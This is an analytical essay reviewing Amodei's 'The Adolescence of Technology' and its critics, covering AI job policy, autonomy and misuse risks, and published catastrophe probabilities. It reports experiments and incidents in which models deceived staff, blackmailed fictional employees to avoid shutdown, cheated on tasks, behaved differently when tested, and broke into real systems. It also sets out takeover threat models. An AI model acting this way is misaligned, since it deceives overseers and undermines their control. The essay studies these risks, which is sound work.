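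Retention credits reward companies that move workers into substantially different roles when they adopt AI. They can preserve jobs during a shock, but they can also keep unproductive companies in business and create opportunities for fraud. The investment accounts would build on those the US government already opens for newborns. They could hold shares in AI companies, but they would grow slowly, so they would be of little help to anyone who loses a job before 2030.

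Most of these measures would do little for people looking for entry-level jobs, the subject of the original warning. A graduate who has never had a job has no earlier wage to insure and usually no right to unemployment benefits. A credit for keeping existing staff doesn't help someone outside the company, and it might make employers less willing to hire. The framework offers payments for basic needs to new entrants who have searched for work without success, but only when unemployment reaches about 10%. Young people could have serious trouble long before that, as the graduate figures suggest.

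Anthropic also started a programme to study AI's economic effects in June 2025, shortly after the Axios interview, which had upset the Trump administration, according to Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*. A year later, the company committed $200 million to research on policies for displaced workers and $150 million to a national fellowship for people early in their careers. If each place cost $75,000 a year, the fellowship would pay for 2,000 one-year places, which would be useful for trying out ideas but very few compared with the millions of jobs in the warning.

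Anthropic says it is not yet ready to recommend specific policies for the worst case. It also warns that some early measures could do harm in that case, because they tie people's income more closely to having a job when jobs may not be available. If unemployment reached about 10% and the economy could not adapt, the company would support government rules and incentives to control how fast firms replace workers. It wants those rules to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others.

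## The five risks in Amodei's January 2026 essay

*The Adolescence of Technology* describes five risks. The first three concern security: AI that escapes human control, small groups that use AI to kill on a large scale, and governments or companies that use AI to take power. The fourth is economic disruption, of which lost jobs are only half, and the fifth is side effects that nobody can list in advance.

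### The adviser and the 50 million geniuses

Amodei derives all five risks from his thought experiment about the 50 million geniuses. The national security adviser first has to find out what they want. If they obey orders, terrorists might hire some of them, or a dictator might control them all. If they trade peacefully, they might put everyone else out of work and collect most of the world's wealth. Even if none of that happened, their inventions could change life faster than people could adjust. Amodei thinks a competent adviser would call the situation the most serious national security threat in a century, "possibly ever".

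At ten times human speed, 50 million geniuses would do as much thinking as 500 million at human speed. In the same passage, Amodei says that AI can work hundreds of times faster than people, which would raise the figure to at least five billion.

Mowshowitz objects in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the country would not stay like this for long. It would use its abilities to build better AI, improve robots and make its chips more efficient, so he thinks it is mostly a mistake to ask how people would live beside it for years. One could reply that the country comes first, and that people who can't manage 50 million geniuses will never get to manage anything cleverer, but this assumes the first stage lasts long enough for people to learn from it. If AI research keeps accelerating as METR found at Anthropic, that stage might last only months.

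### Autonomy risks

Amodei uses "autonomy risks" to mean the danger that AI systems act on goals their makers did not intend and cannot correct. He thinks the country of geniuses would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. It would have no bodies, but it could take control of self-driving cars and other robots, and design new ones. It could also pay or manipulate people to act for it, as many people already act for someone they have never met. Amodei therefore sees the main uncertainty as whether AI would ever choose to take over.

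#### Neither impossible nor inevitable

Some people think AI could not turn against humans, because companies train it to follow instructions. They compare it to a robot vacuum cleaner, which nobody expects to start killing people. Amodei replies that training a model is more like growing something than building it, and that the results have often surprised developers. Models have flattered and deceived users, developed obsessions, and cheated on tasks by hacking the software around them.

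Others think that a powerful AI will seek power almost whatever its makers intended. Their rough argument is that developers train a model on a huge variety of tasks, such as writing apps, proving theorems and designing drugs, and gaining power helps with nearly all of them. AI safety researchers call this pattern "instrumental convergence", because very different goals lead to the same useful means. On this view, the model learns to seek power in general, applies the lesson to the real world, and pushes people aside.

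Amodei regards this as a vague argument that people have mistaken for a proof. He says that in more than a decade of working with AI, he has seen many neat theories about model behavior turn out to be wrong. In his view, a model picks up a vast range of humanlike characters, or "personas", by learning to predict human writing. Later training seems mostly to select among these characters and adjust how they work, instead of giving the model one new goal to pursue by any means.

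This picture makes a relentless search for power less likely, but things could still go badly in other ways. Models are trained on many stories in which AI rebels, and might come to expect this of themselves. A model might reason that people deserve to die because they eat animals, or decide that it is in a video game and has to defeat the other players. It could simply have a paranoid or violent personality. Amodei argues that some of a model's strange behaviours will be persistent and destructive, and that this is dangerous in a very capable system whatever the cause.

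#### The evidence from tests

Amodei draws much of his evidence from Anthropic's experiments. When researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, it deceived the company's employees and undermined their instructions. When they told Claude it was about to be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the off switch. Leading models from other companies often did the same.

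In one experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat on its training tasks but gave it tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, apparently concluded that it was a "bad person", and began behaving destructively in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by instead telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help them understand the tasks, so that cheating no longer implied that Claude was bad. This is fairly good evidence for Amodei's picture of personas, since a system that only pursued a high score would have no obvious reason to behave worse in general after breaking a rule.

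Critics have called such experiments artificial because the researchers set up situations that practically invite bad behaviour. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed. The criticism is weak for the cheating experiment, which used Anthropic's real training environments. It is more reasonable for the blackmail experiment, which showed that a model can blackmail someone but is very little evidence of how often it would.

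Amodei also does not trust tests before release to catch a dangerous model. During some of its safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested. Another model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings to make it believe it was not being evaluated.

AI models may fail together because companies train them in similar ways, which weakens the hope that good AI systems could keep bad ones in check. If ten systems each had an independent one-in-ten chance of turning hostile, all ten would turn hostile in only one case in ten billion. If the same hidden flaw made them turn hostile together, all ten would do so in one case in ten. Mowshowitz adds that people keep each other in check partly because each person can be in only one place and eventually dies, and neither limit applies to AI.

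By autumn 2026 there was also evidence from outside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Both cases fit Amodei's moderate position well, since they involved unexpected, persistent and sometimes harmful behaviour but nothing close to an attempt to take over. The break-in also gives less reason to hope that AI systems will restrain each other, because hundreds of agents joined in.

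#### Character, inspection, monitoring and law

Amodei proposes four defences and describes character training most fully. Anthropic has written a "constitution" that explains the values Claude should have and the reasons for them, and uses it throughout the later stages of training. The constitution contains few firm rules, because the company thinks a model with a stable, decent character will handle unforeseen situations better. Anthropic's goal for 2026 was that Claude would "almost never" go against the spirit of this document. The goal has no numerical threshold, so it is hard to say whether Anthropic met it, but Claude's behaviour on real websites is not encouraging.

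Researchers would use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to check whether the training had worked. Amodei compares it to opening a watch that keeps good time and finding a part that will soon break. Anthropic's researchers can identify tens of millions of internal "features", which correspond to ideas that people recognise, and change a model's behaviour by activating them. They have begun to use such methods to look for deception before releasing a model. In principle this could expose a model that behaves well only during tests. Mowshowitz agrees that interpretability is useful but warns that researchers may believe they understand more than they do.

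The remaining defences are to monitor models in use and publish any problems, and to pass laws that make every large developer do so. Anthropic supported two such laws, SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, which exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei wants to begin with transparency because he doesn't think anyone yet knows enough to write good detailed rules. He says Anthropic has repeatedly found its own voluntary rules too rigid. Mowshowitz calls this a fine place to start but asks where the company would go next, since it had been reluctant to support even modest proposals.

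#### Would humanlike characters survive?

All of this depends heavily on future AI resembling today's models. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), accepts that today's language models are mostly not ruthless but doubts that this will last. He argues that an AI can learn to do impressive things in only two practical ways. It can imitate people, which gives it some human decency, or it can search for whatever actions achieve a desired result. Programs of the second kind tend to exploit every loophole. For example, a program meant to learn that lying is bad may instead learn that getting caught is bad.

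Byrnes thinks imitation can't take AI far beyond what people have already written. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented writing, science and industry. To do the same, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he argues that only results could guide that decision for so long. The human writing they started from would matter less and less over time.

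Humans are the obvious counterexample, since they made all those inventions and most are not ruthless. One reader raised this with Byrnes and suggested that a model might copy both the human way of learning and the social instincts that restrain it. Byrnes agrees that those instincts are what restrain people but says nobody knows how to build them into an AI that learns from results. His argument seems to me the best objection to Amodei's optimism, because he accepts all the evidence about Claude's personality and questions only whether that personality will carry over. It is less certain as a forecast, because developers already rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards results, and Claude has not obviously become ruthless.

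### The dispute over "doomerism"

Amodei's advice to avoid "doomerism" annoyed people who work on AI safety more than any other part of the essay. He defines doomerism as the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, and more broadly as thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious" way. He says that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent and demanded extreme measures without enough evidence, which he thinks made a backlash certain.

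Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this a caricature. He tells Shapira in *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"* that he would just relax if he thought doom was inevitable. In his view, the important question is whether the danger is high enough that companies should change course. He also complains that Amodei never names the people he criticises, so they cannot defend themselves.

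Stewart is right about the word "inevitable". The pessimists, whose best-known book is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believe that disaster is close to certain if companies build superintelligence with present methods. Their view is extreme but not fatalistic, since they campaign to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

Amodei writes that the pessimists assume an AI "monomaniacally" focused on one narrow goal. Mowshowitz quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who says the number of goals is irrelevant. Yudkowsky says writers use the example of an AI that wants only paperclips because it is simple to explain. He argues that an AI that wanted paperclips, staples and a hundred other things could still get more of all of them by taking control of the world's resources.

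This reply addresses how many goals an AI has, but not how it pursues them. A shopkeeper may want money, know that robbing a bank is one way to get it, and never seriously consider doing so. Amodei's evidence about personas suggests that current models are often like the shopkeeper. Mowshowitz expects a sufficiently advanced AI to "get over it", as people who become extremely good at something drop the habits that held them back. Neither side can test this yet, because no AI that advanced exists.

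Amodei also says that people who don't build AI every day badly misjudge how easily a neat argument can fail. But some people who do build it are also alarmed. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

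Mowshowitz and Amodei also disagree about what caused the backlash. Mowshowitz blames a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, and the habit of treating each year without a disaster as proof that the warnings were exaggerated. He admits that the people giving the warnings made mistakes, such as a 2023 open letter calling for a pause and some bills that would have covered models that were too small. Neither he nor Amodei offers much evidence about which cause mattered more.

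Mowshowitz and Stewart also object to the essay's tone. "Autonomy risks" is a mild name for something that could kill everyone, and a hurried reader might not realise what Amodei means by it. Shapira describes a "missing mood": Amodei thinks powerful AI may be one or two years away and that nobody can reliably control it, but he doesn't write like someone who finds that terrifying. Stewart does credit him with telling a large audience that AI keeps getting more powerful and that it could end very badly.

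The law scholar Frazier (2026) welcomes the same advice in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*. He says that when he testifies to Congress, members of both parties repeat exaggerated claims, for example that entire occupations are about to vanish. Amodei has himself warned about entry-level office jobs, which makes the example awkward.

### Misuse for destruction

Even if researchers solve the problem of control and AI does whatever its users ask, Amodei worries about how people will use it. Killing a very large number of people requires both the motive and the ability, and in the past few people have had both. The ability usually takes years of specialised training, and people with the discipline to complete it tend to have careers and families to lose. Exceptions include Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who posted bombs for nearly 20 years, and the Japanese cult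 Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in 1995.

As an invented example, suppose one person in a million wants to commit mass murder on this scale and one in ten thousand has the skill. If the two were unrelated, about one person in a world of eight billion would have both. If AI gave everyone the skill, 8,000 people would. This is what Amodei means when he says that AI will break the correlation between ability and motive. He worries most about biology, because a biological attack could kill millions and is hard to defend against.

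Sceptics first said that search engines already provided the same information. Amodei replies that they never provided all of it, and that a patient adviser who helps a person through each difficulty over weeks or months is much more useful than a collection of facts. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that its models might double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas, and the company added stronger safeguards. These are the company's own estimates, and they are quite uncertain because nobody can safely test the whole process.

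Amodei takes more seriously an objection he says he has rarely heard, that disturbed people may not use such help even if it is available, because the project would require months of patience and they might be among the victims. He calls this "very flimsy protection", because motives change and some terrorists are very patient. He doesn't expect an attack as soon as one becomes possible, but thinks the risk becomes serious when added up over millions of people and several years. Mowshowitz argues that the harm from such attacks varies enormously, so even after a long run of failed or minor ones, the first competent attempt could be the worst event of the century.

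Anthropic's main defence is a second AI system, called a classifier, which watches for dangerous answers and blocks them. On some models it accounts for close to 5% of the computing cost of answering users. A rival could save that money by leaving the classifier out, and no law forbids this. Amodei therefore wants transparency rules now and thinks a targeted law on biological risks may soon be justified. Society could also block attacks at other points, for instance by requiring companies that make custom genetic material to screen orders. An MIT study found that 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order that screening should have stopped. Amodei also supports better vaccines, air purification and early detection, but expects less from them because a disease spreads by itself while people have to organise the response.

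Amodei says much less about cyberattacks. Hackers have already used AI for them on a large scale, including for state espionage, but such attacks are less likely to kill people, and defenders have a better chance of keeping up. The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't fit his categories neatly because it was the kind of attack he discusses under misuse, but the agents coordinated it among themselves.

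### Misuse for seizing power

Amodei thinks we should probably worry more about powerful organisations than about lone attackers. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and informers, some of whom refuse the worst orders, but AI could do the same work without refusing. He lists four dangerous uses of AI: swarms of autonomous weapons, surveillance that can read and interpret nearly all communication, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and strategic advice from what he calls a "virtual Bismarck".

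He ranks four kinds of actor by how much they worry him.

| Actor, most worrying first | Why Amodei worries | What limits the danger |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese Communist Party | China is second only to the US in AI and already has a high-tech surveillance state | It is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity |
| Democracies with leading AI | AI tools need few operators, so a government could turn them on its own citizens | Legal safeguards, some of which are eroding |
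| Other non-democratic countries with large datacentres | They could seize the datacentres and the AI running in them | They don't develop leading models |
| AI companies | They have the models, the expertise and daily contact with up to hundreds of millions of users | They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure |

Amodei isn't sure that nuclear weapons would protect a country from conquest by drones. A powerful AI might find ways to locate submarines or interfere with warning systems, and a takeover through propaganda might never present a clear moment to threaten retaliation. He also doubts that defences could keep up unless the defender had AI of similar power. Recursive self-improvement could keep widening the leader's advantage. METR's findings at Anthropic make this more plausible than it was in January, at least for companies.

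His first remedy, as in his earlier plan for a coalition of democracies, is to deny China chips and the machines that make them. He also wants democracies to use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. He would forbid domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. American law may not prevent such surveillance, since a government could probably record conversations in public places legally and use AI to infer each citizen's loyalties. He is less absolute about autonomous weapons, because Ukraine and Taiwan may need them. His main fear about these weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", since a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

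He suggests that AI companies publicly promise not to build private stocks of military hardware, let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability, or use their products for propaganda. Chief executives rarely name their own industry as a threat of this kind. But the promises would be voluntary, and he has just argued that voluntary safeguards tend to fail under competition.

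Mowshowitz supports the limits on chip sales but thinks the essay's hostile tone towards China makes a good outcome less likely. He also finds it odd that AI companies come last in Amodei's list, and points out that the United States is itself a likely candidate to use AI to impose its will on others. His deeper objection is that democracy could decay even if no one tries to seize power. Governments have had to listen to citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does those jobs, that need disappears in democracies and dictatorships alike.

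### Concentrated wealth

Amodei raises the same problem under economic disruption, where he treats the concentration of wealth separately from the loss of jobs. He compares Elon Musk with the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, whose fortune equaled about 2% of American GDP. The same share in January 2026 would have been about $600 billion, and Musk already had roughly $700 billion, or about 2.3%. As Amodei acknowledges, these percentages compare a fortune with a year's output, so they don't measure the share of the country's wealth that either man owned.

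He expects AI to produce much larger fortunes. He puts the value of all human labour at $60 trillion a year. If AI took a quarter of that market and charged a fifth of the human price, it would earn

$60 trillion × 0.25 × 0.2 = $3 trillion a year.

Investors might value the companies involved at ten times that, or $30 trillion. Someone who owned 5% of them would have $1.5 trillion, equal to 5% of today's GDP and two and a half times Rockefeller's share. But if the rapid growth Amodei expects had doubled GDP by then, the same fortune would be 2.5% of GDP, not much above Rockefeller's share. The comparison therefore depends on whether the fortunes grow faster than the economy.

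The danger is that a few very rich people could have so much influence over government that everyone else's votes would matter little, especially once the economy no longer needed most people's work. Amodei thinks this may have started. Spending on datacentres already accounts for a substantial part of American growth, which gives the government a reason to please technology companies and the companies a reason not to criticise it. Anthropic's record share sale is a small example of the trend he describes.

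Amodei proposes taxes and philanthropy here, as he does for lost jobs, and adds that companies should argue about policy without taking political sides. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Giving away that share would reduce a $1 trillion fortune to $200 billion, a third of the modern equivalent of Rockefeller's. It would not necessarily reduce the donor's influence as much, because donors usually choose where the money goes.

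Mowshowitz doubts that any of this solves the political problem. If people lose their power because nobody needs their labour, he argues, redistributing money won't restore it. He is also more worried about AI systems gaining control of resources than about which people end up rich. Redistribution could still help a good deal, since people with secure incomes can organise, vote and go to court, but they would have lost the power to strike.

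### Indirect effects

The last risk covers problems that could follow even if everything else went well. Amodei gives only examples, because unexpected problems can't be listed in advance. Rapid progress in biology might let people raise their own intelligence, but the treatment might also make them unstable or hungry for power. People might become addicted to talking with AI, join a religion invented by an AI, or let AI direct everything they did and said. A life directed by AI could go well by most measures and still lack freedom. Amodei also asks whether people would find a purpose, and gives much the same hopeful answer as in his earlier essay.

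His main defence is to use trustworthy AI to foresee and help prevent these problems. This is sensible but circular, because it works only if researchers have already solved the problem of control. It also requires AI companies to care about their users' long-term interests when an addicted user may be more profitable.

Mowshowitz finds it odd that Amodei accuses others of sounding like science fiction and then worries that medical progress might make people power-hungry. He says that every unnatural gift in a story has to come with a downside, but real technology doesn't follow that rule. Mowshowitz slightly misdescribes Amodei's example, which is about raising intelligence, not extending life. But he has a point that Amodei applies a lower standard of evidence to this worry than he asks of the pessimists.

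### Remedies that work against each other

Amodei closes by explaining why he can't just recommend the strongest remedy for each risk. If democracies take more time to make AI safe, autocracies may overtake them. If democracies build AI weapons and surveillance to stay ahead, their own governments may misuse them. A very strict response to the danger of bioterrorism could itself lead to a surveillance state. And if many people lose their jobs while a few become enormously rich, governments will have to deal with the other risks while the public is furious.

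Amodei proposes easing the conflict between safety and speed by denying chips to autocracies. If that put them a few years further behind, democracies could use some of the lead to build AI more carefully. Democracies could lose that lead if a rival stole a finished model, since the rival would not need the chips to train its own. The essay doesn't discuss how well companies could prevent such theft. Companies in democratic countries would also have to use the time for safety instead of racing one another, which is why he wants common rules for all of them.

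In January, Amodei thought anything beyond this slight moderation was untenable, and said stronger measures would require stronger evidence of imminent danger. By September he seemed to think he had such evidence, calling the exponential pace of AI a "warning sign that we need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*.

### Remedies, warnings and marketing

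Reviewers outside AI safety were less interested in the argument about doom. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, noted that Amodei had given most of the warnings before, though sometimes in less stark terms or with later predicted dates. Kahn thought the remedies were more newsworthy, especially the demand that rich people and AI companies help cover the costs of the disruption.

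Kahn also called the essay partly "a novella-length marketing message". Many of Anthropic's safety measures make its models more reliable, and businesses will pay for reliability. Amodei also repeatedly cites Claude's constitution, which sets the product apart from its rivals. Kahn didn't think this made Amodei insincere. Quartz was harsher, noting that Anthropic released an update to Claude on the day the essay appeared and that Amodei was collecting revenue from the "trap" he described. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not be 'Mature' Enough for Advanced AI* remarked drily that his company would go on developing AI. These commercial interests are a reason to look closely at remedies that would also help Anthropic, though they have no bearing on whether the five risks are real.

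Frazier did so more carefully than most. He liked the essay's emphasis on evidence and narrow rules, and wanted laws to include expiry dates so that legislators would have to check whether the laws had worked. But he thought the essay gradually stopped distinguishing powerful AI from what he calls "Boring AI", so people who read only extracts might want strict rules for ordinary software. He also reported that start-ups dispute Amodei's claim that exempting companies below a revenue threshold spares them the burden of the new laws. If the start-ups are right, rules written to control dangerous AI could protect the largest companies from competition and so worsen the concentration of power that Amodei fears.

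## The probabilities they give for catastrophe

Amodei's January essay describes five dangers but doesn't give an overall probability for them. In interviews, he and some of his colleagues have given numbers, usually because someone asked for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Their figures range from 0% to 25%, but they were answering different questions.

### Five figures

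| Date | Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amodei | "maybe 10% or 20%" | "this will go wrong" | None given |
| Autumn 2023 | Amodei | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation | None given |
| July 2025 | Benjamin Mann, co-founder | 0–10% | Existential catastrophe or another "extremely bad outcome" | None given |
| September 2025 | Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
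| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | The next decade |

Amodei gave the first figure on stage at a conference, when a journalist asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist. *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reports that he also guessed things would "go really well". His autumn figure was for a more exact outcome, which Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* quotes as the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization".

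At a public event in Washington in 2025, Amodei said he hated the term p(doom), then gave a 25% chance of things going really badly and a 75% chance of them going "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The two add up to 100%, so he left out mixed results. If AI cured most cancers and also put 15% of people out of work, it isn't clear whether he would count that as going badly or well.

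In July 2023, while he was still at OpenAI, Jan Leike put the probability of catastrophe at 10–90%. With a range that wide, he seems mostly to have meant that nobody should be confident either way. Leike now works at Anthropic on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Hubinger gave his figure in reply to Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 100 million views within days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and that he told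 Axios he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

His argument was narrower than most headlines suggested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it is under, not fake. He said researchers see the danger but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not make this decision alone. He thought the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable.

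Coxon gave no probability. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and added his own estimate of more than 10%, but the two were talking about different periods. "The end of the decade" is about four years away, and "the next decade" ends in 2036. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* gives the rest of Hubinger's reply. He thought present models carried little risk and was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. He also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning such a system and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

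Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, backed Coxon without giving a number and wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. The published figures don't show this, since Mann is a co-founder and his estimate is lower than Hubinger's. But Mann gave his estimate 14 months earlier. Coxon also says that many executives choose words that "sound sensible" in the press and express more fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), though outsiders can't check this.

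### Why nobody should average them

The five figures don't all refer to the same outcome, so their average would not be the probability of any single event. Human extinction is one kind of civilisational catastrophe, so its probability must be lower than that of all such catastrophes together. Amodei could accept Hubinger's 10% for extinction and still give 25% for catastrophe overall, with the other 15 points covering, for example, a permanent dictatorship or a terrible war.

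Estimates of catastrophe can depend heavily on which outcome is being forecast. In 2023, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, put the chance of human extinction as a result of powerful AI at about 20%, and the chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building such AI at about 50%. Quoting only one of these figures could misrepresent how worried he was.

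Estimates also differ in whether they assume that the AI arrives. Hubinger's figure includes the chance that nobody builds superintelligence by 2036. If he put that chance at 50%, his probability of extinction in the cases where it is built would have to be over 20%. By contrast, Christiano wrote in September 2026 that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies built it without better alignment, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Getting an overall probability from his forecast would require an estimate of how likely companies are to do that.

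For the same reason, Amodei's figures don't show a rising trend. The 25% he gave in 2025 was already the top of the range he gave in 2023, and the 2025 question was looser.

### Judgements without a base rate

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from how often similar houses have burned. That frequency is called a base rate, and there is none for AI that outthinks people, because there are no past cases. When Mann gives his estimate in the interview transcribed as *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025), he says there are very few "reference classes" to rely on, and that even people who have studied forecasting find it hard to judge probabilities below 10%.

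The numbers therefore summarize what somebody believes after weighing arguments, and two sensible people can weigh the same arguments and differ tenfold. In 2024 the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said his own impression was above 50%, but he gave 10–20% after allowing for the views of people who disagreed with him. Events cannot show that any of these people is well calibrated. If a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 25% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about 25 of them, but Amodei's forecast concerns only one event.

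The figures still have some use, because they at least exclude the view that the danger is negligible, which the phrase "there are risks" does not. Axios argues that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while other people hear a safety alarm. It compares this to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Mann made a similar comparison, saying that most people would think twice about a flight with a 1% chance of killing them. If anything, the comparison is too kind to the companies, because people can refuse a flight but can't opt out of the risk from AI.

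### What researchers and forecasters say

| Who answered | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, late 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent loss of human control | Median 5%, or 10% on one wording |
| Superforecasters and AI researchers, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | About 0.4–3% |
| 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |
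| Experts, superforecasters and the public, May–June 2026 | An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | Median expert 62%, superforecaster 70%; public 35% |

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record on short-range questions. They were far less worried about extinction than Amodei or Hubinger in 2022. But a later study found no correlation between accuracy on near-term questions and long-term forecasts, so their record may be weak evidence that their extinction forecasts are accurate.

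AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from the group behind the 2023 survey, says that four versions of the question gave similar answers. The mean on one version, which covered the next 100 years, was 14.4%, nearly three times the median, so a minority must have given very high figures. Hubinger's 10% is further from these researchers' 5% than it looks, because his figure covers a decade and theirs covers a century. Spread evenly, his is about 1% a year and theirs about 0.05%, roughly a twentyfold difference. The risk would not really be even, and the researchers may well have changed their minds since 2023.

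Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in the survey. He argued that many of the questions took the "existential-risk perspective" for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The survey went to about 20,000 people and roughly one in seven answered. People who find the subject absurd may have been less likely to respond. The group of 59 is also a selective sample, because few people who consider AI safe choose to work on AI safety.

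The last row concerns a much smaller disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked about an event on the scale of a plane crash or a very expensive computer failure. According to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet and doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Damage on that scale would meet the institute's definition about 23 years early, even if nobody died.

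### "Our odds are good"

In January 2026, four months after he said 25%, Amodei wrote that the risks can be overcome and that "our odds are good". He also rejected the idea that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles".

Taken literally, these statements are consistent. A 75% chance of success means odds of three to one, which most people would call good, and an outcome with a 25% chance is not probable. Misalignment is only one of his five risks, so its share of the 25% must be smaller. The phrase "from first principles" further narrows his claim to a denial that theory alone shows AI will probably turn out badly. In the next sentence he calls misalignment a real risk with "a measurable probability".

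The essay's good odds are conditional, applying "if we act decisively and carefully", while the 25% estimate had no such condition. Suppose the risk is 10% if governments and companies act well and 40% if they don't, and that the two cases are equally likely. The overall risk is then 25%, but the odds are good if governments and companies act well, so both statements are true.

Hubinger's remarks are harder to reconcile with the essay. It is difficult to see how the odds can be good if the company has no plan for the most dangerous system it might build, unless one expects somebody to find one in time. Hubinger wrote eight months later, when self-improvement was going faster than Anthropic had expected. Amodei may have grown more worried by then too, but he has not published a new figure.

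### Should anyone build something they give such odds?

Many people objected to Hubinger's post, including the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. The objection is that a 10% chance of killing eight billion people is, on average, 800 million deaths. No regulator would license a factory with that risk, and the people at risk have not agreed to it.

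The usual reply is that Anthropic can't remove the danger by staying out, because others would build the technology anyway. What matters on this view is the difference that the company makes:

effect of taking part = risk with Anthropic − risk without Anthropic.

If the risk were 25% without a careful developer and 20% with one, taking part would cut the risk by five points and prevent 400 million deaths on average. That would be an enormous good, even though a 20% risk is horrifying. By the same reasoning, the company would be wrong to join the race if doing so raised the risk from 25% to 27%. The five published figures can't show whether Anthropic raises or lowers the risk, because each one describes a world where Anthropic already exists.

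Whether Anthropic raises or lowers the risk depends on at least three things: how likely it is to build superintelligence first, how much safer its system would be, and how much its presence makes everyone hurry. Suppose the risk without Anthropic is 24%, and Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of building superintelligence first, in which case its care would halve the risk. That would lower the overall risk by four percentage points. If the extra competition added three points, Anthropic's net effect would be to lower the risk by one point, but if it added five, the net effect would be to raise the risk by one.

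Some evidence favours the company. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the first Claude by about six months to avoid starting a race, and that it published the first responsible scaling policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies, so Anthropic's example may have made other companies' models safer. But OpenAI released ChatGPT during that delay and the race began anyway. One company's restraint therefore achieved little, although the race evidently started without Anthropic. The Next Web notes that Anthropic dropped a unilateral commitment from its own policy in February 2026.

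The evidence that Anthropic adds to the competitive pressure is more recent. Hubinger says self-improvement is happening faster than the company expected, which gives its rivals a reason to speed up. Coxon describes the company as "locked in a race to get there first" because it believes nobody else will act responsibly. Any developer can reason this way, even though only one can be the most careful.

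The weakest part of the company's case is its claim about how much safer its system would be. Marks says current methods can nudge a model towards better behaviour but nothing can robustly align it. Marks also says models from several developers have recently hacked their way out of tests and into real companies. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, it matters much less who builds it first, and assuming that the company would halve the risk is too generous. Hubinger's admission that there is no plan therefore damages the argument more than his 10% estimate does.

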